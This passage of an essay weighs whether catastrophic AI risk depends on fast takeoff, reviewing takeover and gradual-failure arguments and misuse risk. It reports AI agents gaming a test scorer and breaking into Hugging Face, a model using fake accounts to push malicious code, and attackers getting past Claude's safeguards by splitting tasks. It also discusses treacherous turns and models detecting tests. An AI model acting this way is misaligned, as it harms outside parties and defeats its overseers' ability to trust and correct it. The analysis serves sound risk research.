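Garfinkel expected gradual progress to expose problems while they were still small. His example was a robotic gripper that was supposed to learn, in simulation, to handle an object, but instead learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only looked as if it was succeeding. If more capable AIs were prone to deception, he thought, people would see more serious cases before they saw disastrous ones. He also thought that many of the safety methods developed on weaker systems would work on stronger ones. But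 he admitted that people can see a problem coming for decades and still handle it badly, as they have with climate change. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, noting that models were already reasoning in 2024 about how to avoid retraining and the industry did not shut down. So Garfinkel was right that there would be early warnings, but they only help if people change what they are doing in response.

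Another of Garfinkel's criticisms doesn't depend on takeoff speed and may be more damaging. Advocates of the classic case often argue that most of the aims an AI could have would be dangerous, so a real AI will probably have a dangerous one. Garfinkel replied that most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open, yet nobody expects real planes to fly that way. The risk depends on how engineers choose among the possibilities. If he is right, AI is less dangerous whether takeoff is fast or slow. A sceptic trying to show that the risk is small would do better to develop this point than to argue about GPT-5.

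In 2020 Garfinkel was also uneasy about how much money and how many careers depended on arguments that existed only in a few blog posts. Philosophers have since examined some of these arguments more carefully. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, review one they call the Problem of Power-Seeking. Its main steps are that advanced AIs might seek power, that they might get it, and that the result could be catastrophic. None of these steps requires a fast takeoff, although one would make it easier for an AI to get power before anyone could react.

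### Automated research in AI 2027

AI 2027, a recent scenario, does rely on rapid progress, which comes from automating AI research. AI takes over the programming first and then the rest of the research. Most of the progress from useful assistant to superintelligence happens within 2027. In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Harms uses the scenario to show that continuous progress can still end in an intelligence explosion.

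The dates in AI 2027 would be wrong if automated research sped up progress less than the scenario assumes. The philosopher William MacAskill guesses that full automation would compress three to five years of progress into one, and puts the chance of a much larger explosion at 10–20%. But the people in AI 2027 get many opportunities to notice the danger, and they lose control because they are racing a competitor and do not stop. Clara Collier considers this a strength of the scenario, in which humanity fails for "pretty plausible, conditional, human reasons". People could fail for the same reasons over ten years, although they would have more chances to change course.

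### The dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares make the boldest claim, that building a superintelligence with anything like today's methods would almost certainly kill everyone. In the first version of her review of their book, Collier called the intelligence explosion "load-bearing for everything that follows". Harms, who works at their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), checked her claim against reviewer Peter Wildeford's list of the book's main claims.

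Harms argued that the first four claims do not depend on speed: superintelligence is possible, developers grow AI systems without understanding them, training an AI to act nicely does not give it nice aims, and nearly any AI would find power useful. The fifth claim is that humanity gets only one chance to give a superintelligence the right aims. Harms guessed that Collier was really objecting to this claim, and Collier agreed. She withdrew the term "load-bearing" but still thought that the book needed a discontinuity.

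Much of the argument that followed was about the book's takeover story. A fictional company, Galvanic, leaves an AI called Sable to think overnight for sixteen hours. Sable reasons mostly in long lists of numbers instead of English, and during the night it develops ways of thinking that Galvanic's safeguards fail to catch. It works out how to escape and eventually takes over the world. Collier saw a clear discontinuity here, because Sable acquires overnight a completely new ability and desire to escape and carry out a plan to take over the world. A commenter objected that earlier models in the story had similar thoughts but lacked the skill to act on them, and that Sable combines about three technical advances, as real new models sometimes do. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, added that Yudkowsky and Soares had modelled the overnight run on the performance of OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of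 abstract puzzles. Another commenter thought Collier had some details wrong but agreed that Sable's abilities jump in a way that breaks the company's oversight.

Collier seems right that the story contains a discontinuity, though it is roughly as big as some past ones. It is dangerous because it falls at the point where the safeguards stop working. As Harms had pointed out, the story contains no fast takeoff before people lose control. Collier's stronger point is that a story can't show that safeguards *must* fail. She asked why, if Sable is a more capable version of models people have already studied, nothing they learned from those models would help contain it.

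### Does gradual progress give people more than one chance?

Harms replied with a comparison to an asteroid on course for Earth. Engineers already know a great deal about spacecraft, and all of it would be useful, but they could still have time for only one attempt to deflect the asteroid. Bensinger addressed gradual progress more directly. He imagined a ruler who feels safe from a coup because he gives his general only one new soldier a day. Eventually the general has enough soldiers to succeed, and tests of his loyalty from before then may be poor evidence of what he will do now.

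The example of the general shows how small steps can lead to a sudden disaster, but it leaves out how others respond. Whether a coup succeeds also depends on how many soldiers the ruler has, and he could be recruiting too. Collier similarly argued that no particular level of intelligence is enough to take over the world, because the outcome depends on how people and other AIs respond. Takeover stories also tend to rely on advanced biology, and the biologists she consulted were very sceptical that an AI could do it without many slow experiments in real laboratories. She expected a wide range of ability in which AIs outperform human experts but still could not defeat humanity. A slow takeoff would help most in that range, because people could use those AIs to study and guard against the next ones.

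MacAskill made a similar objection in a short review of the book. He argued that developers can test AIs in a wide variety of situations, and he criticised Yudkowsky and Soares for neglecting the possibility of gradual progress. Bensinger replied that they had left it out because it made little difference, and he compared the choice between a gradual and a sudden takeoff to driving off a 200-foot cliff or a 2,000-foot one. He argued that even if test scores rise smoothly, no one can predict from them when a particular dangerous ability will arrive. He thought today's safety research was relevant to superintelligence but insufficient.

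MacAskill replied by asking how anyone could be so confident that the work would be insufficient, particularly if nearly human-level AIs helped with it and people used other safeguards to buy time. The cliff analogy doesn't answer this good question, because both cliffs are high enough to kill the driver, and the dispute is about whether AI will be that deadly. MacAskill expects AI research to accelerate massively, but he puts the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at somewhere between 1% and 10%. Bensinger thinks humanity will probably die even if progress is slow. They disagree mainly about how hard it is to give an AI safe aims.

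The book's argument does not need a fast takeoff. It requires that AI eventually become far more capable than people, have aims that conflict with theirs, and reach a point where it could win before anyone has learned enough to make it safe. A discontinuity would make the last of these more likely, but it could also happen if people run out of skill, caution or willingness to stop. To show that catastrophe is nearly *certain*, however, Yudkowsky and Soares must establish either that a discontinuity would make earlier lessons useless or that the problem is too hard to solve even with years of practice and help from AI. They have done neither. A review in Lawfare similarly finds that the book leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in taking over, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman one.

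Whether catastrophe is likely or certain matters much less to a government than to a philosopher. MIRI's *The Problem* calls human extinction the "default outcome" if governments do not halt AI development. A commenter objected that having three years to work with nearly human-level AIs would make a takeover seem about a third as likely. That would lower an estimate of 90% to about 30%.

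## How could misaligned AI cause a catastrophe if progress is gradual?

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, who expected a slow takeoff, describes a world in which companies and governments have used many AI systems for years and people still lose control. He thought failure would probably look more like this than like the best-known takeover stories, in which one AI gets far ahead of everything else and then attacks. He expected people to lose the ability to steer society so gradually that they might never agree it was happening. Later, they might lose their remaining control in a sudden breakdown.

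### Getting what you can measure

Christiano starts by noting that trial and error only works on goals that someone can measure fairly soon. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of message and keep whichever works. It can't do the same to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because nobody can measure whether his answer is right. Similarly, police can count reported crimes much more easily than they can tell how much crime they have prevented. Institutions already tend to pursue whatever they can count. Machine learning makes this worse because it can search through far more strategies than people can, including ones that improve the number without achieving the goal it was meant to measure.

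People would notice some of this and correct it. If an AI advising the police found that crime figures fall when victims have trouble reporting crimes, someone could ban the trick or choose a better measure. Christiano expected such repairs to work for a while. But as the systems became harder to understand, people would need AI to find the tricks too, and they would have to train that AI on something measurable. Eventually companies would make much of their profit by manipulating customers and regulators, while advisers manipulated shareholders into believing that their money was changing the world. A country that slowed this down would fall behind economically and militarily.

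There might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. People would be getting richer for a while, and well-informed people could disagree about whether the AI systems' aims were any worse than those of corrupt officials. The absence of obvious trouble would therefore not be a reliable sign of safety. But it would also be hard to tell whether Christiano was right, because an ordinary technology with ordinary faults would be expected to produce years of prosperity with some manipulation too.

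The AI systems in this story are misaligned because they pursue a score instead of what people wanted. It is a separate question whether people could also lose influence to AI systems that do exactly what their owners ask.

### From influence-seeking to a breakdown

The breakdown begins with AI systems that seek influence. Developers train an AI by trying huge numbers of slightly different ways of behaving and keeping those that score well. An AI that wanted influence for its own ends would also score well, because a good score gets people to use it.

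Christiano did not know how often training would produce such an AI. Many different aims would lead an AI to seek influence, while the intended aim is a narrow target, so influence-seeking might be common. Ben Garfinkel's point about aeroplane windows applies here, since the outcome depends on how engineers choose among the possibilities. Christiano gave a related reason for optimism, which is that training changes an AI in small steps, so the AI might acquire roughly the right aims while it is still too simple for scheming to improve its score. He nevertheless thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

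If training made AI systems seek influence, that tendency would be hard to remove. If developers give more responsibility to systems that seem honest, seeming honest becomes the best way to get responsibility. Developers could use other AI systems as monitors, but monitors only help while they can outthink the systems they are watching, and their own training might have made them seek influence too.

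For a long time, the influence-seeking systems would mostly be useful, earning money for their owners and giving sensible advice. Occasionally one would fail badly, such as an automated company that takes its customers' money and disappears. Christiano expected people to understand the danger in general terms but delay expensive precautions until they had a clear *warning shot*, a harmful but survivable incident that alerts people to a larger danger. If people were good at stopping small failures, they might never get a medium-sized one to serve as that warning.

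Meanwhile society would depend more and more on automation, until it could no longer recover if many systems failed together. Christiano calls such a failure a *correlated automation failure*. This could happen without the systems coordinating, because the same change would affect all of them. An AI that misbehaves while society can still recover risks losing its position, but once society can't recover, the AI may do better by preparing for the aftermath. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack could set off the collapse. The first few systems to fail would make the crisis worse, which would put other systems in situations unlike anything in their training. Afterwards people probably couldn't get rid of the powerful AI systems that remained. People could also lose control quietly, if generals gave an order and found that their automated army ignored it.

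So a collapse could take days even if AI had improved smoothly for decades. Christiano still thought these problems would be worse if progress was relatively fast, and that with a fast enough takeoff they would play out inside one AI laboratory instead of across the world. But he was "scared even if we have several years". In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he said that removing almost any one of the risk factors he listed would still leave some risk.

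Christiano argued on the podcast AXRP (2021) that it would get harder for people to stop relying on AI, even if they saw where things were heading. He imagined a society that has handed its work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. People would have no other way to get the work done, and by then the AI systems would be powerful enough to stop anyone who tried to reverse the change. This is a good argument for keeping alternatives available, but it doesn't show that people will fail to do so. Christiano also conceded that any precise picture of a catastrophe is very unlikely to come true in detail.

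### A failure with no leader

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, described a catastrophe for which no single AI or person is mainly responsible. The main story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) begins with software that helps managers run their companies. It works so well that it replaces most managers, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Automated companies in construction, materials and utilities start trading with one another and with robotic factories, forming a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Within a few years, nearly all of their human workers have left with generous payments.

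Goods are very cheap by then, so it is hard to persuade a court that the companies are harming anyone. Their boards can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or only keeping them content. By the time everyone realises that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the companies for basic needs and the companies' facilities are well defended. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines do not.

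Critch then retells the story with different details but the same ending. In one version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules grow faster, and the stricter ones relax their rules or lose importance. Critch calls this pattern a *robust agent-agnostic process*, meaning one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. In a harmless example, a group of friends is walking to a restaurant, and if the person in front wanders off, someone else takes the lead and the group still gets there. In the production web, competition keeps the process going, so shutting down one company or fixing one AI would change little. Critch tells both slow and fast stories of this kind, and asks readers not to focus on the speed.

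These stories weaken Srinivasan's balance-of-power argument. In the production web, no company dominates the others, but people are not part of that balance.

However, competition alone does not fully explain the ending that Critch's stories share, and repeating that ending in three stories doesn't make it more likely. A commenter on a discussion of the essay asked why a company with well-aligned AI couldn't automate and produce just as efficiently, then spend its resources as its shareholders wished. If it could, competition would not push out companies that serve people. Critch's stories avoid this problem by assuming that the companies' true objectives are opaque and resulted from training for productivity. The stories are therefore most convincing as an account of how competition could spread misaligned AI, and they need some reason why aligned AI would be slower or more expensive.

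### Carlsmith's six premises

Stories like these can show how a disaster might happen, but not how likely it is. Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate the probability in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considered AI systems that outperform the best people at something that brings power, such as science, hacking or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would help those plans succeed. Carlsmith gave each step of the argument a probability, assuming the earlier steps were true.

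| What happens by 2070 | Probability, given the rows above | Probability of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Building ones that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that will, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
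| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

None of Carlsmith's six premises specifies a takeoff speed. The 2070 deadline applies to the whole sequence, which leaves room for AI to improve over decades. Carlsmith separates five ideas that people often combine: a fast takeoff, a discontinuous one, one that leaves a single actor far ahead, an intelligence explosion, and an AI that repeatedly improves itself. He thinks each could make an important difference, but he assumes none of them. He also doesn't assume that a single AI would end up in charge, pointing out that chimpanzees are powerless even though no one person or institution rules the world.

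The speed of takeoff affects the probabilities in the calculation. Carlsmith gave a 35% chance that the damage would stay below $1 trillion, partly because he expected smaller failures to alert people first. He also thought it far from certain that damage on that scale would lead to a permanent loss of human control, especially in a slower takeoff. Suppose a slow takeoff halved the probability of each step, from 65% to 32.5% for damage reaching $1 trillion and from 40% to 20% for permanent loss of control. The final result would fall from 5.1% to about 1.3%. That is a large improvement, but 1.3% is still a serious risk of permanently losing humanity's future.

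On Carlsmith's original numbers, the calculation also gives about a 14% chance of more than $1 trillion of damage, nearly three times the chance of an existential catastrophe. In the illustration with a slow takeoff, it is still about 7%. A trillion dollars is roughly six times what Hurricane Katrina cost, and much less than Covid-19 cost the United States. Damage on that scale might not amount to a catastrophe if it were spread over many incidents, but governments would ordinarily try to prevent it.

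These numbers are rough guesses. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. Splitting an argument into many steps can also make the total too low, because people hesitate to call any step nearly certain. Carlsmith checked for this by reducing the argument to three premises and again got about 5%, though he was by then used to thinking in terms of the longer version. He also worried that most of the people he discussed AI with were already concerned about it.

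In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The early premises have since become easier to accept, because companies now build and use AI agents on a large scale and plainly have strong incentives to do so. Treating the first two premises as certain and keeping Carlsmith's original figures for the rest gives about 10%.

### Would people fix misalignment while AI is still weak?

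The main objection to all this comes from Garfinkel, who argues that gradual progress gives people time to find and fix the faults. Carlsmith accepted much of it. Weak AI systems are easier to correct and worse at predicting when someone will catch them. A frightening failure could lead to product recalls, new laws or an international ban. After several nuclear accidents, the United States and other countries cut back on nuclear power, perhaps more than they should have, and scientists have largely avoided human cloning for ethical reasons. Carlsmith thought such corrections might well be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

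A misaligned AI can be very profitable. Nobody will sell an assistant that constantly ignores instructions, so the systems that reach the market will be ones that perform well in tests, and some of those may still have dangerous aims. Carlsmith imagines that scientists have bred chimpanzees much cleverer than people. The chimpanzees will design vaccines or plan election campaigns in return for food and entertainment, but they would take power for themselves if they had the chance. Even if everybody knew this, some people would use the chimpanzees during a pandemic or to win a senate race, and their opponents would then have to use them too or lose.

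Trying to fix a misaligned AI may also hide the problem. If developers penalise an AI for lying, it may learn to be honest, or it may learn to avoid only the lies they can detect. Both would improve its test results, but the second could lead to what Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and turns against humans once it is strong enough to succeed.

In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, the model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models have behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic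 and the institute disagree about why. Better training might explain the improvement, or the models might be recognising that they are in a test. If experts can't settle this for current models, a falling rate of bad behaviour is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

Competing companies may go ahead with an AI even when everyone can see that it is misaligned. Making an AI safe takes time and may make it less capable, so a careful company risks falling behind a careless one. The more companies there are, the more likely it is that at least one will underestimate the danger or decide to accept it. Carlsmith compares this to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, but emissions are still a problem. His more hopeful example is the drug industry, where companies also race to be first to market but have not abandoned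 safety, possibly because of regulation, legal liability and pressure from customers. If that is the right comparison, it weakens the slowdown argument, because people would be fixing misalignment early partly thanks to the kind of rules that its supporters consider unnecessary.

Governments could reduce the obstacles created by profit and rivalry, but concealment is a harder problem because people might not know that anything still needed fixing. Its seriousness depends on whether AI's ability to hide its aims improves faster than people's ability to detect them with help from other AI. In the worst case, AI systems would learn to avoid getting caught before they ever misbehaved openly, but that has not happened, since they misbehaved quite openly in 2026.

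### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. It let three researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, study the agents' behaviour. The researchers published their findings in August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

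In a summary under the same title, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face (Greenblatt, 2026). Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They mistakenly believed that it would fail them if it could tell that they had cheated. Some agents sacrificed their own runs to gather information for the others.

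This looks much like the first half of Christiano's account. OpenAI wanted to know how well the agents could hack, the agents pursued the score, and they harmed an outside company along the way. They did this without superintelligence or a takeoff. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), thought the incident matched earlier predictions even more closely than he had imagined possible. He is right about the agents' coordination and how far they went for a trivial goal.

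The incident is much weaker evidence for influence-seeking. The agents mostly sought access to other systems to pass a test, and the investigators found no general plan to gain lasting power. The agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, since they aimed most of their trickery at the scorer. The setting also encouraged bad behaviour, because OpenAI had told the agents to hack and a substantial share of the tasks were impossible to complete in the intended way. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and refused to take part.

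The break-in gives some support to both sides of the argument about fixing faults early. People discovered it, the harm was limited, and OpenAI shut down the internal model responsible for most of the activity. But OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. Smaller failures therefore began about two months before the break-in, and either nobody noticed them or the response was inadequate. The investigators could not say which, because they looked almost entirely at one week in July and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards.

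A single incident also doesn't show how common such behaviour is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives a rough indication for one company. It describes four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests, after being told they were in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other case as bad, so such incidents seem to have been very rare. However, Anthropic's first, much smaller search had missed one of the four, and the larger one relied on Claude to review the records that looked suspicious.

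### Why the risk from current models is low

So far, it seems that current models probably couldn't cause a catastrophe, despite these incidents. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company had missed. It also listed several ways this could be wrong. For example, models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believed, and their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as they got bigger.

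In October, METR's researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause it. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the company's evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied on Anthropic's own internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but removed nothing.

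For the slowdown argument, why METR found the risk low matters more than the finding itself. The risk might stay low if developers had learned to give AI the right aims, but if it is low because AI is still too weak, it will rise as AI improves, and slow progress will only delay the increase unless people use the time to improve alignment and monitoring. The delay may also be shorter than "slow" suggests. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models to be low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated AI research.

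## Do AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks depend on takeoff speed?

An AI that is far too weak to take over the world can still help someone carry out a biological or cyber attack. The harmful aim comes from the attacker, so the AI can be perfectly obedient. It also doesn't have to improve itself or outclass other AIs. METR's finding that current models are mostly too weak to cause a catastrophe was about misaligned AI, so it doesn't settle how dangerous these models are when people misuse them. Sacks's argument about a rapid takeoff doesn't settle that either.

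### What the risk of misuse depends on

A simple model of the risk multiplies three things:

expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage if it does

*Uplift* is how much an AI system raises a person's ability to do something harmful, compared with other tools such as a search engine. More uplift makes an attack more likely to succeed, and wider access to capable models lets more would-be attackers try. Better defences make success less likely and limit the damage. None of this depends on how fast AI will improve. If an existing model gives enough uplift to enough people, the risk will be there even if nobody trains a better one.

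The risk can also jump when AI improves smoothly, because an attack usually takes some minimum level of skill and many people may be just below it. Suppose 100 people could carry out an attack without AI help, 10,000 fall slightly short, and a million fall a little shorter still. A model that gives the 10,000 enough help raises the number of capable people from 100 to about 10,000, and a slightly better model raises it to about a million. If one person in a million would carry out the attack, the expected number who are both willing and able rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 to about 1. Nobody knows the real numbers, and they may be much less alarming than these, especially for attacks that also take money, equipment or rare materials.

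Under this model, sceptics could fairly argue that the risk is small by showing that AI adds little to what an attacker can already do, or that defences are good enough. But they would have to show this separately for each kind of attack.

### Close competition makes dangerous abilities easier to get

Sacks found it reassuring that the leading models were similar in capability and that open-source models were cheap and nearly as good. But this raises the risk of misuse, because an attacker whom one model refuses can try another. If five companies each have a 90% chance of keeping their safeguards intact for a year, and their failures are independent, the chance that all five succeed is 59%.

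Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the hardest to control. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) explains why in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, repair its safeguards or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, nobody can do any of this for every copy, and users can often remove the safeguards the developer trained into the model.

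The best open-weight models are only months behind closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by looking up when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The lag seems to be longer for hacking. AISI put it at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI estimated six to seven months in October (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

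The lag between closed and open models may no longer be shrinking. AISI's latest results suggest that it has held roughly steady since July, and Epoch AI found an average overall lag of four months in the first part of 2026, up slightly from the three months it reported the previous October. But even with a steady lag, any ability the best closed models have today will be available to everyone within months. If the closed models stopped improving, the open ones would probably catch up. Slower progress at the frontier would therefore do little to keep existing abilities away from attackers.

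Price matters too. AISI tested models on a simulated attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. At advertised prices, a full run with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost about $85. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, got equally far for about $46. However, the simulated network had no defenders, so a good result doesn't mean a model could break into a well-protected company.

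### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to make its open release less dangerous by removing cyber-related material from the model's training while keeping general coding tasks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company said it did not want open weights to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts to its hacking skills solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The cuts doubled the failure rate, but the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3%, so someone who switched from the old free model to the new one still got a far better hacking tool. A rival open model from DeepSeek scored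 85.7%, so an attacker who wanted a little more ability could have got it elsewhere.

Moonshot noticed that its model got steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as training continued. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that Moonshot traced part of this improvement to security material mixed into general training data. Coding and hacking skills overlap a great deal, so developers can make a model more dangerous without meaning to. Moonshot deserves credit for publishing the comparison, but its principle of staying behind the best closed models sets no fixed limit. Open models can still become more dangerous as long as closed ones do so first.

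AISI has since tested the released model on three new simulated networks with stronger security. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi did about as well as an Anthropic model from June, although neither completed the hardest test. That is a lag of about five months, so removing the material doesn't seem to have put Kimi unusually far behind.

Other open-weight developers have done less. The safety nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got around the next version's safeguards 64–100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's own protected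 models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making a competitor look careless, but SaferAI's result makes Anthropic's finding easier to believe.

### Why AI companies tightened their biological safeguards

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than its earlier models had, including filters to block conversations about making biological and similar weapons, and tighter security against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic's rules required these measures once a model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make or obtain such a weapon. The company had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it could no longer rule it out. In one test, people who had Opus 4 while writing plans to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet.

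OpenAI took a similar step in July with ChatGPT Agent, and in August with GPT-5. It too lacked definitive evidence that the models could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and described its decision as a precaution. GPT-5 fell short of people's hopes for AGI, and its disappointing launch helped to spread the slowdown argument, but OpenAI still thought the model might be dangerous enough to need extra biological safeguards.

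More recent models have gone further. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached the company's threshold for helping with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which covers novel kinds. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden improvement.

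These are the companies' own judgements, and they err on the side of caution. Making a working weapon also takes much more than a good written plan. Researchers have to watch people use AI in a laboratory to find out how much it helps in practice.

### What happened when novices tried it in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The participants spent eight weeks on five tasks that together stood in for the work of making a virus, using a harmless substitute. They had no human instructors and could try each task as often as they liked.

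Four of the 77 people with AI finished the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, either overall or on any single task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, and the people with AI became less convinced over time that it was helping them.

This is the best evidence that worries about novices were premature in 2025. The available models included Claude Opus 4, for which Anthropic had switched on its stronger safeguards, and the researchers used versions without the filters that would normally block dangerous requests. In a companion survey, experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 27% of people with AI would finish the core tasks, compared with 12% of people without it. They underestimated how hard the work was and overestimated how much AI would help.

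But the trial could easily have missed a real benefit, because so few people succeeded. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing the core tasks, a trial with these success rates would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks and generally got further through the steps. Hong and colleagues combined the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI may have had no effect, or even slightly reduced success, but a fivefold increase looks very unlikely.

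The trial is weaker evidence about the present. Its participants were mostly undergraduates with four hours of training in how to use AI. It did not test people with existing laboratory skills, who may be better at spotting a model's mistakes, and the models are now more than a year old. On the other hand, the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and did not require participants to obtain materials, which a real attacker would have to do without attracting attention. The trial is a reason to worry less about novices with 2025 models than the companies' written tests would suggest. Whether it is reassuring about the models of late 2026 depends on whether laboratory help has improved as quickly as test scores, and a similar trial with current models would be the obvious way to find out.

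### How much AI already helps hackers

Some evidence on cyberattacks comes from real attackers. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attackers got around Claude's safeguards by splitting the work into innocent-looking tasks and pretending to be a security firm testing its clients' defences. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at only a few important points.

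Anthropic had detected the campaign in mid-September, about five weeks after Sacks announced that the doomers had been wrong. The attackers used an ordinary commercial product, and the campaign didn't require any company to be far ahead of its rivals. But only a few of the break-ins succeeded, and Claude sometimes made up passwords or presented public information as secret. A capable spy agency could have attacked the same targets without AI, though probably with more staff. The campaign is therefore good evidence that AI makes attacks cheaper, but weaker evidence that it makes new ones possible.

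That changed somewhat with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Fasano and colleagues describe it as the first AI that could build a sophisticated *exploit* (a working method of breaking into software through a flaw) from start to finish without human help. AISI considered the gains made by Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that spring among the largest since it began testing. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software.

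By late September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's had arrived, and that one of them, GLM-5.3, was free to download. They did not show that GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview at everything. Still, defenders had had only about five months to use the new ability before attackers could get something like it without asking a company for access. The Five Eyes intelligence alliance had also warned that AI was making cyber threats faster and more sophisticated. Risky Business News' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* took this to mean that governments no longer believed they could keep such abilities out of the wrong hands.

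The news site Clubic reported in November 2026 that the year's count of recorded software vulnerabilities had already passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. But the share that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%.

If that percentage holds steady, the number of exploited vulnerabilities grows with the total. At 1.4%, 100,000 vulnerabilities would include 1,400 exploited ones, compared with fewer than 700 in all of 2025. The rise in the total isn't entirely bad news, though, because most of these flaws existed before anyone recorded them, and defenders can only fix the ones they know about. The count also doesn't measure how much damage the exploited flaws did.

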